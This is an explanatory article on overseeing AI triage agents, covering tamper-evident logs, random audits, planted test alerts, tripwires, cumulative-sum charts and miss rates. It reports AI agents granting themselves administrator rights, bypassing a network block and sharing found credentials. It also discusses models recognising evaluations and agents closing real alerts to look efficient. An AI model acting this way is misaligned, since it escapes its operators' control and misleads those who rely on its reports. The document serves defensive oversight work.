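Someone with full control of a computer may still be able to edit its log. On 26 June 2026, agents at OpenAI gave themselves administrator rights on the package server and created two new administrator accounts within ten minutes, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents could have tampered with any log of their actions that was stored only on that server.

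A safer design sends each log entry immediately to a separate computer, where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so another organisation or department should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

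Which program writes the log entry also matters. If a triage agent reports that it searched the login records and found nothing, the log should contain the query the database received as well as the agent's account, so that an auditor can see whether the agent searched the wrong week.

A mismatch between two logs can trigger an alert. *Alarm Suppression*, a page by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, proposes looking for alarms that are suppressed or acknowledged without a matching operator action. The proposed rule does not trigger an alert when an authorised person made the change. This avoids many false alarms, but it misses authorised people who have got used to silencing real warnings.

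### Random audits of closed alerts

An accurate log can show that an analyst closed an alert as "benign" at 10.14, but not whether the analyst was right. To find out, somebody has to investigate a sample of closed alerts.

Suppose a tool closes 100 alerts a month, 6 per cent of them are real on average, and reviewers thoroughly check ten at random each month. The chance that all ten are harmless is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent, so the audit has about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one real alert. Over three months, or 30 checks, that chance rises to about 84 per cent (1 − 0.94³⁰).

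The result depends on how many real alerts the reviewers recognise. If they recognise only two in three, as the original analysts might, the chance of finding one falls to about 34 per cent in a month and 71 per cent in three months. Reviewers should therefore come from outside the team where possible and should not see the original decision until they have made their own. A program should choose the sample, since a manager may pick the cases that are easiest to defend.

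Small audits are poor at finding very rare attacks. If one closed alert in 1,000 is real, ten checks have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A team can improve its chances by checking more alerts where a miss would be most costly, as long as it corrects for this when it adds up the results:

| Type of alert | Closed | Checked | Found to be real | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 |
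| Administrator accounts | 100 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 28 |

Each alert checked in the first row represents 20 closed alerts, and each in the second row represents two. The best estimate is that 2.8 per cent of the closed alerts were real. Dividing the five real alerts by the 95 checks would give 5.3 per cent, which is too high because administrator accounts make up a much larger share of the sample than of the closed alerts.

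Audits also supply the training labels that are missing when analysts investigate only the alerts they find suspicious. Engineers can avoid the bias from analysts' choices by training the tool on the audited cases, using the same weights. The labels still depend on the reviewers' judgement, and with only a few real alerts in the sample, the estimates will vary a lot from month to month.

### Planted test alerts

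When real attacks are too rare for audits to find, a team can add test alerts whose correct answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns that the threat was a test, whether or not they spotted it. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, which they could not calculate from real bombs because those are far too rare.

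The tests also address people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for targets in cluttered pictures that imitated baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything seem to stop searching sooner and to answer more readily that nothing is there. Unlike people with alarm fatigue, who may never look, they can miss a rare target even while trying to find it.

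Researchers dispute how far this effect extends. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that many misses came from pressing the usual button too quickly, and that people caught these errors when they could correct their answers. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches. Stanton et al. tested alarm messages instead of pictures and found that detection depended on how fast the alarms appeared, but not on whether 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them were targets. Even 2 per cent is far higher than the share in many security centres, so the result may not hold there.

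Planted alerts mainly help a triage team measure how many attacks it detects. If analysts escalate 45 of 50 planted attacks, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, and the true rate for attacks like these is probably between about 78 and 97 per cent. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the detection rate is falling. The team needs to remove the planted alerts from its statistics and training data afterwards. It also needs a quick way to confirm whether an alert is a test, so that analysts don't dismiss a real attack as a drill.

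The measures OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face break-in include "deception-based tripwires". The company doesn't describe them, but a typical tripwire is a false password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, in which false alerts outnumber true ones because attacks are rare. Suppose there are ten attacks among a million events a day. A tripwire that catches half the attacks and wrongly reacts to one harmless event in ten million would produce five true alerts a day and about one false alert every ten days, so about 98 per cent of its alerts would be true. OpenAI's agents might well have triggered one, because on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials, confirmed that their accounts had write access and posted them for other agents to use.

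Automated probes regularly test whether security controls work. A probe might try to reach the internet from a sealed test environment and check that the attempt fails and raises an alert. This would reveal a disconnected sensor, which otherwise looks the same as a working sensor that has detected nothing.

A probe tests only the routes its designers thought of. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached a public website. A probe that repeated the failed attempts would have indicated that the block was working.

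People and AI models can also learn to recognise tests. A screener who has seen the same stored image of a gun many times may recognise it without searching the bag properly. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so a triage agent may recognise planted alerts and handle them carefully while being careless with real ones.

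Testers can make planted attacks harder to recognise by replaying real past attacks, with new names and times, through the normal alert system. Random audits provide a further check. The program draws the sample after the agent has closed the alerts, so the agent can't predict which ones a reviewer will examine. If the agent catches 95 per cent of planted attacks but audits suggest it catches only 70 per cent of real ones, it may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy.

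### Fixed references and the cumulative-sum chart

Audits and planted alerts can show that a team's judgement has slipped, but a detector whose baseline follows the readings may never raise the alert in the first place. A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by comparing every reading with the same normal level and adding up the differences. If *S* is the running total, *x* the new reading, *m* the normal level and *k* a small allowance for ordinary variation, then:

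new S = the larger of 0 and (S + x − m − k)

The chart raises an alert when *S* passes a limit. Take the program that leaks 2.5 MB of memory an hour, which never triggered the self-adjusting detector. With an allowance of 5 MB and a limit of 50, the chart catches it at the eighth hourly reading:

| Hour | Memory above normal | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
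| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 15 | 52.5 |

By then the program has leaked only 20 MB. A much slower leak of 0.1 MB an hour takes 82 hours to trigger an alert, but by then it has used only 8.2 MB. The running total works because it adds up small excesses that would each look harmless alone. It will still miss any permanent increase smaller than the allowance.

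A team can use the same chart to monitor its own decisions. Suppose analysts closed 88 per cent of alerts when the team set its standard, and the share then rises by half a percentage point a week. With an allowance of one point and a limit of five, the chart raises an alert in week seven, when the share reaches 91.5 per cent. Somebody then has to explain the rise, which may have a good reason, such as a noisier tool.

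A fixed reference causes false alarms when normal conditions change. If a harmless software update permanently adds 10 MB, the running total grows by 5 every hour and passes the limit at hour 11. The alerts then continue until someone resets the normal level, a step that a moving baseline makes unnecessary.

Resetting the reference level can let drift return. Five resets that each raise it by 10 MB would hide an increase of 50 MB. Teams should therefore reset the level only with evidence that the new one is safe, and the chart should keep showing the total change since the first approved level. Teams can also run two detectors, one with a moving baseline to catch sudden surges and one with a fixed reference to catch slow growth.

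### Measures that closing real alerts cannot improve

A triage agent can reduce its workload and its average time per alert by closing alerts about real attacks. Some measures of alert fatigue can be lowered in the same way. For example, Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. An agent can reduce this rate to zero by closing every alert unread.

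Closing another alert cannot lower an agent's miss rate, which is the share of real alerts that it closes. In the earlier comparison of two triage agents, each handled 1,000 alerts, 20 of them real. Agent A closed 880 alerts, of which one was real, so its miss rate was 5 per cent. Agent B closed 970, of which ten were real, so its miss rate was 50 per cent.

Outside a test, nobody knows these rates exactly, but reviewers can estimate them through audits. If they check a tenth of the closed alerts over ten such batches, they should find about one real alert in 880 checks for Agent A and about ten in 970 for Agent B. That difference is enough to raise serious doubts about Agent B, even though it looks far more efficient than Agent A.

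Evaluations should report the miss rate together with the analysts' workload, because an agent that sent every alert to an analyst would miss nothing but save no work. For tools that filter alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend setting the miss rate first and then measuring how much each tool shortens the queue. If a company allows a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, Agent B's is too high, however much time it saves.

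Dividing the number of missed attacks by the number of closed alerts would be a mistake. Ten missed attacks among 1,000 closed alerts give a miss rate of 1 per cent. If a new rule adds 9,000 harmless alerts and the agent closes them all, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent, even though the company has still missed ten attacks.

A manager could also make the result look better by auditing less, since reviewers who check fewer alerts will find fewer misses. The company can prevent this by reporting the highest share of real alerts that the audit hasn't ruled out, which rises when a team cuts its audits. If reviewers find no real alerts, that figure is about 1 per cent after 300 checks but 10 per cent after 30.
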